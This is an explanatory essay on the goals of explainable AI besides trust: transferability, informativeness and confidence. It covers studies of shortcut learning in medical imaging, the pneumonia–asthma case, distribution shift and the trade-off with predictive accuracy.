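# Transferability, informativeness and confidence as goals of explainable AI, and their trade-off with predictive accuracy

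## What explainable AI is meant to achieve besides trust

Explainable AI is research on making AI systems understandable to people. Some researchers build models simple enough for a person to follow. Others build separate methods that give some account of what a model does when nobody can follow the model itself. Both groups usually justify their work by appealing to trust. They argue that a doctor or a loan officer should not rely on a system without some idea of how it reaches its answers.

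Besides trust, the aims that surveys of the field list include transferability (knowing where a model will keep working, and reusing what it has learned in another setting), informativeness (giving a person useful information beyond the prediction itself) and confidence (knowing how stable and reliable a model and its explanations are). Many researchers also believe in a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, in which making a model easier to explain makes it less accurate past some point. Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on what the explanation is for.

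### Models, scores and explanations

Most of this research concerns supervised learning, in which a developer trains a computer program on many examples with known answers, such as the records of past patients and whether each one survived. Each example has features (such as age and blood pressure) and a label (the known answer). Training adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions are close to the labels, and the result is a model. Because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, developers hold back some of the data as a test set and score the model on that. Predictive accuracy, in the broad sense, is how well a model's predictions match the truth on data it was not trained on, whatever score one uses.

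The plainest score is the share of correct answers. It misleads when one answer is rare. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a model that calls everybody healthy is right 99 percent of the time and useless. Researchers therefore often report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one:

AUC = (positive–negative pairs ranked in the right order) ÷ (number of positives × number of negatives)

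Two sick patients and three healthy ones form six pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and a model that orders five of them correctly has an AUC of 0.83. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. A model that calls everybody healthy also gets 0.5, because each tie counts as half. AUC depends only on the order of the cases, so a model can have a high AUC even if its probabilities are far too high or too low.

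An interpretable model is one whose own workings a person can follow. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether blood pressure is over 150, and the branch they lead to gives the prediction. A generalized additive model (GAM) is more flexible than a linear model because it gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight. It adds up the heights of the curves, so a reader can plot the effect of a feature such as age and see where it rises.

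A black box is a model whose workings a person cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The standard example is a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of arithmetic with millions of parameters or more. An ensemble of hundreds of decision trees is also a black box, even though a person could read any single tree.

Post-hoc methods are separate from the black-box model and explain its behaviour after training. Some, such as the well-known LIME, fit a local surrogate, a small linear model that imitates the black box near a single case. The surrogate's weights indicate what mattered in that case. Feature attribution methods, such as SHAP, score each feature for its part in the prediction. A saliency map marks the regions of an image that would most change the output if altered. Other methods explain by example, retrieving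 the cases that the model represents most alike internally, so that a doctor can see which earlier tumours this one resembles.

An explanation is not guaranteed to match what the model really does. How closely it matches is called its fidelity. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, warns that changing a single pixel can make a saliency map look very different. He also describes a system in which one program chose actions and another learned to explain them by imitating explanations from human players. Those explanations could sound right regardless of how the first program had chosen its actions.

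### What a test score leaves out

Lipton observes that scoring a supervised model requires only its predictions and the true labels. He reasons that people who also ask for an interpretation must want something the score does not capture. He attributes this demand to a mismatch between the formal objective of supervised learning, which is performance on a test set, and what matters once the model is in use.

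Lipton argues that interpretations serve objectives that people consider important but struggle to model formally. In one of his examples, an employer wants hiring decisions to be productive, ethical and legal, but ethics and legality are hard to express as a number to maximise. In another, a medical researcher hopes to find causes, while training rewards any correlation that lowers the error. He also notes that developers usually create the test set by randomly splitting one dataset, so a high test score is weak evidence of how the model will perform on next year's patients or in a setting where people change their behaviour because of the model.

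If someone adds the missing objective to the score, for instance by testing the model on data from the hospital that plans to use it, that reason for wanting an interpretation no longer applies. Lipton names richer performance metrics as a direction for future work. So for any goal of explainable AI, it is fair to ask whether an explanation serves it better than an improved test would.

Lipton is also unhappy with the way researchers call models "interpretable" as if everyone agreed on the meaning. He separates three levels at which a person might understand how a model works:

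- Simulatability concerns the model as a whole. A person can take the input and the parameters and, in a reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. (Researchers now use the word for explanations as well, to mean how well a person can work out a model's output from its input and its explanation.)
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Even the weights of a linear model can disappoint here: the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.
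- Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For a linear model one can prove that training will arrive at a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. For deep networks there is no such guarantee.

No family of models is therefore interpretable as such. A decision tree with thousands of nodes may be harder to think through than a compact neural network. A model can also be simulatable without being decomposable, since a person can work through a two-line rule by hand without knowing what its inputs stand for. This contradicts *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 works by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2020), which treats every simulatable model as decomposable and every decomposable model as algorithmically transparent. Lipton also points out that linear models often match deep networks only after someone has heavily processed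 their inputs, which makes them less decomposable, whereas deep networks take raw inputs that at least mean something to a reader.

### The nine goals

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define an explainable AI system as one that gives details or reasons to make its functioning clear to a particular audience. They therefore list the goals they found in the literature together with the people each is for. The last column below counts the works they cite under each goal, and one work can appear under several.

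| Goal | What people want from the explanation | Main audience | Works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Information that relates the model's answer to the user's own decision | Everyone | 111 |
| Transferability | The limits of the model, and knowledge to reuse elsewhere | Domain experts, data scientists | 50 |
| Accessibility | A way for non-experts to take part in developing the model | Product owners, managers, people affected by decisions | 31 |
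| Confidence | Evidence of stability and reliability | Domain experts, developers, managers, regulators | 15 |
| Fairness | Signs of bias or unfair treatment | People affected by decisions, regulators | 14 |
| Trustworthiness | Assurance that the model will act as intended | Domain experts, users affected by decisions | 9 |
| Interactivity | The ability to adjust and question the model | Domain experts, people affected by decisions | 8 |
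| Causality | Relationships worth testing as causes | Domain experts, managers, regulators | 7 |
| Privacy awareness | Knowledge of what private data the model has captured | People affected by decisions, regulators | 1 |

Informativeness is the most common goal, stated in more than twice as many works as transferability, which comes second. Part of the reason is rule extraction, which condenses a complex model into readable rules. According to Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, almost all work on rule extraction cites the need for a simpler account of what the model does inside. Trustworthiness, which several researchers call the primary aim of the field, is the stated goal of nine works. These counts cover only stated goals and do not measure whether the methods achieved them.

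How often each goal appears also depends on which literature one reads. Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, searched for publications that treat explainability as indispensable for meeting somebody's needs, and sorted more than 100 of them under 29 goals. Trust is the most common goal, with 78 works. Transferability has three, and informativeness does not appear under that name. The difference probably arises because Barredo Arrieta and colleagues were classifying techniques for particular types of model, while Langer and colleagues drew on several disciplines and on arguments about why explanation is needed. It therefore doesn't show that the field has lost interest in trust, but there is little evidence that explanation increases trust. Of the 78 works, 67 contain no empirical test of the connection. Among the 11 that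 do, Langer and colleagues count two with positive evidence, three with mixed results and six that are inconclusive.

### Why trust is not enough

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. A model is trustworthy with respect to a "contract", a stated task or standard, if it is capable of keeping to it. Trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. The paper proposes testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If people trust a system because of its polished interface, their trust will not change when the predictions get worse, which shows that it was unwarranted.

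Explanations can have the same effect as the polished interface. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and the language models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read a model's explanation of its answer and estimated how likely the answer was to be right. Their estimates hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own predicted probabilities, which participants did not see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. Longer explanations made people surer but no better at judging the answers. The AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a single sentence with only the answer and how sure the model was.

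*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) suggests that asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor way to learn whether it helped them. In the study, online workers learned chess tactics with the help of an assistant. Some got empty explanations ("This move is the most advantageous") and others got useful ones ("This forks the king and rook with your pawn"). The two groups were about equally satisfied, but in a later test without help, those who had read useful explanations scored 0.129 on a measure of speed and economy of moves, compared with 0.102 for those who had read empty ones. The study is small, with 70 people left in the test after the researchers filtered out careless attempts. It also doesn't show that any explanation pleases people, because participants who got no explanation were no less satisfied than the rest.

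People may not correct their trust through experience either. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on repeated conversations with an AI adviser. Participants adjusted to the quality of the advice only when they learned the right answers afterwards. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong on every earlier trial was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People often get no such feedback when they use AI in everyday life.

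Explanation and trust are only loosely connected on average. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19, which corresponds to roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Results varied between studies much more than chance would produce. A low correlation need not mean that the explanations failed, because a good explanation of a bad system ought to reduce trust, for instance by exposing a fault that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) makes this point against the assumption that explaining a system makes people trust it more, which it calls, following earlier researchers, the explainability-trust hypothesis.

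A trustworthy model need not be explainable. *Trust in AI* (2022) gives the example of doctors, who trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust, which rests on a record of observed behaviour, like the trust patients place in a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Intrinsic trust comes from following the system's reasoning and finding that it agrees with one's own idea of good reasoning. A layperson with no such idea gains no intrinsic trust from even the most readable decision tree. A good record is worth less as a basis for extrinsic trust when the test cases do not resemble those the system later handles, which is the mismatch Lipton described.

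Lipton complained that nobody defines trust. If trust is just the belief that a model performs well, test results can justify it for an accurate model without any interpretation. If it is a feeling of ease, an explanation might produce that feeling and serve no other purpose. A more useful definition is confidence that the model will do well on the real objectives in the real setting, including knowledge of which cases it gets wrong. Handing over control adds little risk if the model fails only where people also fail, but somebody should keep watching it if it fails on cases that people find easy.

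Some researchers still put trust first. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) treats trustworthiness as the main goal of explainability. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) shares the American defence research agency DARPA's aim of calibrating users' trust, but recommends systematic verification and certification by domain experts as a more reliable way to achieve trustworthy systems than post-hoc explanation. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) argues that, in medicine, one cannot infer trust from accuracy alone, and that plausible but unfaithful explanations cannot secure it.

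This position is reasonable if "trust" means calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in each situation. But making trust itself the goal does not calibrate it. To rely on a system to the right degree, a doctor has to find out for which patients it stops working, how much its output would change if the developer retrained it on slightly different data, and what it detected in this patient that she missed. These are questions of transferability, confidence and informativeness, respectively. Explanations that answer them can lead to appropriate trust, but an increase in trust without those answers is not a benefit.

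### Whose goals they are, and which rest on others

The nine goals differ in kind. Fairness is a property of a model or of the decisions people make with it. Stability can belong to a model or to an explanation. Interactivity depends on the interface, and trust is a state of mind. *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* (2026) sorts goals like these by their target, which is what has to change to meet the goal: the AI system, the explanation method, the explanation itself, the human user or an institution. Confusing the targets leads to wasted effort, as when a bank tries to fix a biased credit model by adding a clearer explanation, which leaves the model biased.

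Langer and colleagues group the goals of explainable AI by who holds them. They distinguish users, developers, affected parties (such as patients and job applicants), deployers (the people who decide to bring a system into an organisation) and regulators. Users want a usable system and a sound basis for trusting it. Developers want to verify that the system works as intended and to improve its performance, and Langer and colleagues also assign transferability to them. Affected parties care about fairness, deployers about acceptance and legal compliance, and regulators about trustworthiness and accountability. Where the literature did not link a goal to a group, Langer and colleagues used common sense to choose one, so the assignments are rough.

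The goals of explainable AI can conflict. An explanation that persuades users to accept a mediocre system serves the deployer but harms the users, who needed a reason to be careful. The same term can also refer to different goals. Langer and colleagues use "confidence" to mean that users feel confident, while Barredo Arrieta and colleagues use it to mean that the model is reliable. The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show that these are different things.

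*Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI* sorts goals by target and also orders them by dependence. An arrow between two goals in its diagrams means that the first must hold before it makes sense to pursue the second. Trust and accountability come late in this order because they presuppose more basic properties, such as fidelity (the paper's term is "faithfulness") and robustness (resistance to small or hostile changes in the input). In one worked case, a person overseeing an AI system has to reject malicious inputs and correct errors. Doing this well depends on safety and security, which depend on the robustness of the system. The paper bases that robustness, in turn, on the robustness of the explanations. In the other case, an auditor checks a system before it may go on the market. The chain starts with explanations that the auditor can obtain, understand and learn from, continues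 with the system's own properties, and ends with legal compliance and informed consent.

Confidence, in Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' sense, belongs near the start of such a chain. They describe it as a generalisation of robustness and stability, and hold that an unstable model cannot yield trustworthy interpretations. If the apparent reasons for a model's outputs change whenever someone retrains it, they are not very informative either. The diagrams deserve some caution because their authors call them interpretive, report no large-scale empirical validation and expect that other experts would draw them differently.

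One of the arrows makes a model's robustness depend on the robustness of its explanations. This makes sense only as a claim about what an overseer can know, since a model can be robust whether or not anybody explains it, but she can learn nothing about it from an explanation that changes erratically. Langer and colleagues distinguish satisfying a goal in substance (the system really is fair, or robust) from satisfying it epistemically (somebody is in a position to know that it is). Explanations can contribute to the knowledge for every goal on the list, but they contribute to the substance only sometimes, and often indirectly, when a developer repairs a fault that an explanation exposed. The distinction matters a great deal for transferability. An explanation may reveal that a model relies on a quirk of one hospital's records, but the model will still fail at the next hospital until somebody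 changes it.

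## Transferability: knowing where a model will still work

Transferability mainly means being able to judge where a model will still work. For example, before a hospital adopts a model that another hospital developed, somebody has to judge whether it will work there, and for which patients. The term's other meaning is the reuse of what a model has learned.

People can often reuse a model without an explanation of how it works. Developers of medical image models, for example, routinely take a network trained to sort everyday photographs and continue its training on X-rays without needing to understand it. An explanation helps when someone wants to apply one particular relation from a model to a new problem. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted the same type of interpretable model to two hospital problems and plotted its curve for age in each. In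 the model of deaths from pneumonia, being over 85 instead of under 50 multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.8. In the model of which patients return to hospital within 30 days, even an age of 90 raises the odds of returning by only about 3 percent. A doctor who sees both curves knows not to apply the pneumonia curve to readmissions.

### What changes between training and use

Judging where a model will work means anticipating distribution shift, a difference between the data a developer trained the model on and the data it meets in use. Let P be the distribution of cases and outcomes behind the training data, and Q the distribution where people use the model. A loss function ℓ measures how far a prediction f(X) is from the true outcome Y. The quantity at stake is the difference between two expected errors:

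error under P = E_P[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

error under Q = E_Q[ℓ(Y, f(X))]

shift gap = error under Q − error under P

The term "shift gap" comes from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), which defines it with the opposite sign. An ordinary test set estimates only the error under P. A small gap doesn't guarantee a useful model either, since a model that gives everybody the same prediction may have almost no gap and still be useless.

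Some shifts in the data change only the mix of cases, as when a model is moved to a hospital with older patients. Others change how a feature relates to the outcome, so the relationship the model learned no longer holds.

An explanation could help by showing which features the model relies on. Someone who knows the new setting can judge which of these features will relate to the outcome there as they did in the training data. That person can then have the developer repair the model or restrict its use to cases where those relationships still hold. The judgement takes outside knowledge, because the training data contain no information about how the new setting differs. A doctor, for example, may know that the next hospital uses different scanners. This process can fail if the explanation has low fidelity to the model, the doctor does not recognise a doubtful feature, or the repair throws away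 useful information.

### Pneumonia and asthma

Caruana and colleagues describe the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. On one dataset, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that turns its weighted sum into a probability. But another system in the project had learned a readable rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients.

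The pattern linking asthma to fewer pneumonia deaths was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But using the pattern to decide who can safely stay at home is dangerous, because asthmatics are at much higher risk without that care. The developers reasoned that the neural network must have learned it too. They knew several ways to correct this, such as removing the asthma feature, but they worried about what else the network had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might recommend sending them home. So they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

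Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the project's datasets, which has 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom died. They trained several models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. Their preferred model was a GAM with added terms for 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features, such as age and cancer. A reader can view each pair's term as a heat map.

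| Model | Can a person follow it? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | No | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (an ensemble in which each part corrects earlier ones) | No | 0.849 |
| GAM | Yes | 0.854 |
| GAM with pairs of features | Yes | 0.858 |

On this dataset, the neural network of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02, so it performed roughly as well as the best GAM. The GAM learned the asthma pattern too. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, patterns the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. An expert can delete such a term or redraw its curve. Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't bias the overall level of the predictions.

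The AUCs in the table don't measure what such a repair achieves. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model that treats asthma as dangerous would probably score slightly worse on them. A test at another hospital would not have exposed the fault either, if doctors there also sent asthmatics to intensive care. The explanation revealed a fault that a better test could hardly have revealed, short of a trial that put patients at risk. Lipton uses this case to show that using a model can invalidate it, because once doctors act on the low predicted risk, asthmatics no longer get the care that made their risk low.

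The model that is most accurate on past data can be the worst one for triage. Suppose a hospital has 400 beds and the records of 1,000 pneumonia patients: 200 with asthma, all fairly young, 200 older patients without asthma, and 600 younger patients without asthma. It admitted the asthmatics and the older patients and treated the rest at home. Four of the asthmatics died (2 percent), as did 40 of the older patients (20 percent) and 30 of the younger patients without asthma (5 percent). If the asthmatics had been treated at home, 30 percent of them would have died. Younger patients without asthma do equally well at home or in hospital. The next 1,000 patients are just like these, and the hospital now gives its beds to those with the highest predicted risk.

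| Model (invented) | Ranking, from highest risk | AUC on past records | Asthmatics sent home | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the data on asthma | Older, younger, asthmatic | 0.71 | 200 | 130 |
| Ignores asthma | Older, then all others tied | 0.68 | 150 | 116 |
| Corrected by a doctor | Asthmatic, older, younger | 0.55 | 0 | 74 |

The AUCs rank the models in the reverse of the order one would want. Once the hospital acts on the model with the highest AUC, that model's AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.43, worse than a random ranking. Deleting the asthma feature prevents only 14 of the 56 extra deaths, because the model then can't distinguish asthmatics from other young patients. To prevent the rest, someone has to add the knowledge that asthma is dangerous.

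### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Asthma was a named feature in the pneumonia records. Images have no named features, and a model can rely on details that nobody thought to record. Researchers call such a detail a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but isn't evidence of the thing the model should detect. A typical shortcut is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. The network therefore performed better on patients who already had a drain and had the least need of a diagnosis.

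In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how well such models work at hospitals they weren't trained on. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks on X-rays from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, then compared the AUC on new patients from the same source with the AUC on patients from elsewhere.

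| Training data | AUC on the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The score of 0.931 is misleading, because the same network reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH when Zech and colleagues tested it on each hospital separately. It did so well on the mixture because 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent at NIH, so it could put most pairs of patients in the right order just by recognising the hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. Another network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9 percent of the images from the two hospitals. Heatmaps suggested that it used details such as the labels that mark the patient's left or right side.

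To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. When it was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the score on the mixture rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. The network trained on the pooled data did at least as well in Indiana as the other two, so there is no sign that pooling made it worse there. The danger is that a hospital would buy the network expecting it to score 0.931.

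Early COVID-19 detectors were a more extreme case. Their developers often took all the positive images from one source and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector with 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites, and about 112,000 negative ones from NIH. It did well on new images from those sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, had the same problem.

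DeGrave and colleagues then used saliency maps to find out why. Besides the lungs, the maps highlighted left-right markers, image edges and the position of the shoulders. To check the maps, the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. This lowered the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 5.6 for the positive image and raised them by 13.9 for the negative one, a much larger effect than swapping random patches of the same size. They also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals almost as well as at familiar ones. A detector that uses these as shortcuts might therefore pass a test at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that testing at new hospitals is not sufficient and that explainable AI should be a precondition for clinical use.

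### Can explanations reveal a shortcut nobody suspects?

DeGrave and colleagues had reason to expect shortcuts because they knew how developers had assembled the data. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations also help someone who doesn't suspect a particular shortcut. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images as a shortcut. They called a model "spurious" if adding the shortcut to an image of another class switched its answer to the shortcut's class more than 85 percent of the time, and "normal" if this happened less than 10 percent of the time.

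They compared saliency maps with a similarity score for images, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and anything above 0.75 is high. For hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, when compared with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. But the maps of the normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. So the maps can reveal a visible shortcut if somebody shows the model an image containing it, but they also often suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur.

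A user who doesn't know about the tag may only look at images without it. On those images, the maps of the spurious and normal models had a similarity of 0.75 for one method and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no reliable warning. Even where the similarity is low, the user in practice has no normal model for comparison, and a map cannot highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

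Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Among people who had no warning about shortcuts and saw no explanation, the median rating was 4 for both the normal and the spurious model. Saliency maps lowered the rating of the spurious model to 3, but people still did not reject it. Among those who had been warned, only the group shown explanations from a method called TCAV rejected the spurious model, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so somebody has to think of the right concept first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), a reply from the same year, was more hopeful. It offers another way to score explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown, and according to its subtitle, some "may be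 effective".

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the false alarms. The researchers trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In one version, 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent watermark, which made it a useful shortcut. In another, half of each had it, and in the third there was none. The researchers measured how much importance five attribution methods gave to the watermarked area. Whether the test image had a watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the model at all.

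The experiment by Clark and colleagues casts doubt on a famous success of explainable AI, in which researchers took a heatmap as evidence that a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. The classifier may well have relied on the watermark, but the experiment suggests that the heatmap would have looked similar if it had not.

Newer methods make up for some of these weaknesses by combining explanations of many cases. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) summarises saliency maps by meaningful regions of the image and detects shortcuts that occur in only a small fraction of cases. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) cut out the parts of recordings that explain a classifier's decisions, had AI models describe them in words, and had a language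 model look for recurring concepts. They found that an applause detector relied on laughter. Their method avoids the obstacle in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, because nobody has to think of the shortcut beforehand. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also searched through concepts, and found that a general-purpose model used pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads to decide whether a chest X-ray was abnormal. Shortcuts therefore also occur outside the small, specialised networks of 2018 and 2020.

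Other methods change the input and observe how the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) applies this approach to models that take both an image and text. It measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a decision and flags cases that depart from the model's usual pattern. The method caught every planted image shortcut and 73.8 percent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms, but the test sets were small, with at most 15 inputs per group.

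Some shortcuts are hard to see in any map. *Mask of Truth* (2025) reported that SHAP maps clearly showed a model using pacemakers as a sign of an enlarged heart, but warned that they might miss a shortcut spread over the whole image, such as the noise of a particular scanner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) adds that models can detect a patient's sex in scans where people see no sign of it, so inspecting a map by eye may not be enough.

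Even with a perfect map, someone must still judge what counts as a shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives this judgement to an AI model, which looks at chest X-rays with one learned feature highlighted and scores that feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (clearly spurious). This saves experts a great deal of time. But the instructions already list common shortcuts such as drains, wires and image borders, so the method is better evidence that AI can recognise familiar shortcuts than that it can discover new ones.

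For now, explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. Researchers can check whether a model depends on a suspected shortcut by editing an image or by testing the model on new data where the shortcut is absent.

### What removing a shortcut does to accuracy

Explanations can also help remove a shortcut once someone has confirmed it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repair methods on small image datasets with very strong shortcuts. Methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. The most consistent method edits training images until the model changes its answer, then uses the edited images to retrain the model without the shortcut. Most of the other methods need labels for which images contain the shortcut. People rarely have time to add these labels, and an automatic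 tool that groups similar heatmaps struggled when the features were complex or when exceptions to the shortcut, such as a sick patient without a drain, were rare. There were also too few exceptions in the data used to choose the methods' settings for that choice to be reliable.

In the watermark experiment, one network learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, while the other saw watermarks equally often on cats and dogs. When the watermark is still associated with dogs, the shortcut network has an AUC of 0.92 and the other has 0.89. When the watermark is random, the shortcut network falls to 0.79 and the other stays at 0.89. So avoiding the shortcut lowers AUC by about 0.04 on familiar data and raises it by about 0.10 after the shift. If a developer weights the two scores by how often she expects each situation, avoiding the shortcut gives a higher average once shifted data makes up more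 than about 27 percent of use. An apparent trade-off between accuracy and transferability may therefore depend entirely on the data used to measure accuracy.

A developer need not drop every feature that looks suspicious. Nastl and Hardt compared models that used all the features with models that used only causes of the outcome, on 16 tasks with tables of data about health, employment, education and politics. In every task, the models with all the features were more accurate, both on familiar data and in new settings, and their accuracy fell no more between the two than that of the causal models. For diabetes, the features kept as clearly causal were 4 of 25, including education and former smoking. Adding consequences of the outcome, such as the high blood pressure that diabetes can bring, improved accuracy in new settings. Keeping only the causes is a popular idea because causal relations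 should hold anywhere. In theory it gives the smallest worst-case error, provided that the causal mechanism stays the same, the data include all the direct causes and the other features can change without limit.

*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that some of the non-causal features in these tasks were stable across settings, while some of the causal ones were not. On this view, the experiment shows that the theory's assumptions failed, but does not test what happens when they hold. Nastl and Hardt largely agree, saying that their results do not contradict the theory and questioning only how realistic its assumptions are. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) also notes that a model limited to features with stable relations can be too conservative and do worse than one that uses every feature.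 Readers of an explanation should therefore ask whether a relation will be stable in the new setting. A symptom can reliably predict a disease across settings without causing it, while asthma, which does affect the risk of dying, was a misleading predictor because of how hospitals responded to it.

### When people respond to the model

A relation may also break because people gain from changing the features. Lipton's example is the American credit score. FICO trains its models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The features include a person's debt ratio, late payments and number of accounts in good standing, and anybody who knows this can improve some of them at will. Suppose a person owes 3,000 dollars on a credit limit of 10,000, and so uses 30 percent of it. If she has the limit raised to 15,000 and spends no more, she uses 20 percent, and her score rises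 although she is no more able to repay. FICO and the credit bureau Experian both acknowledge that people can manipulate their credit ratings, and suggest ways to improve them.

Transparency can thus cause a distribution shift, and if enough people manipulate their scores, the score predicts repayment less well. Secrecy offers only limited protection. Lipton notes that people can also fool black-box image networks with changes too small to see. A lender can instead use the readable model to check how easily an applicant could alter each feature without becoming a better borrower. She can get a higher credit limit with almost no effort, but to avoid late payments she has to pay on time, which is what the lender wants.

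## Informativeness: what an explanation adds to a prediction

A model can work well in its new setting and still give its users too little information. Lipton compares this to a doctoral student asking her adviser where to submit a paper. The adviser could just name a conference, but even if his judgement is good, that reply doesn't let her combine his knowledge with her own. If he adds that the conference favours theory, she can tell him that her latest results are experimental, which he may not have known.

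Barredo Arrieta and colleagues add that the problem a model solves differs from the one its user faces. A model may estimate the probability that a patient has a tumour, while the doctor has to decide whether to operate. To use the estimate in that decision, the doctor needs to know what the estimate is based on.

### The model, the case and the world

An explanation can contain information about the model, the case or the world. A developer who finds that a network relies on the left-right markers in X-rays has learned about the network but not about any patient's lungs. A doctor who notices a shadow because a heatmap highlights it has learned something about the patient, even if the network relied on something else. Lipton makes a similar point about explanation by example, where similar earlier cases can inform a diagnosis without showing how the model works. Testing whether users understand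 a model is therefore different from testing whether they make better decisions with it.

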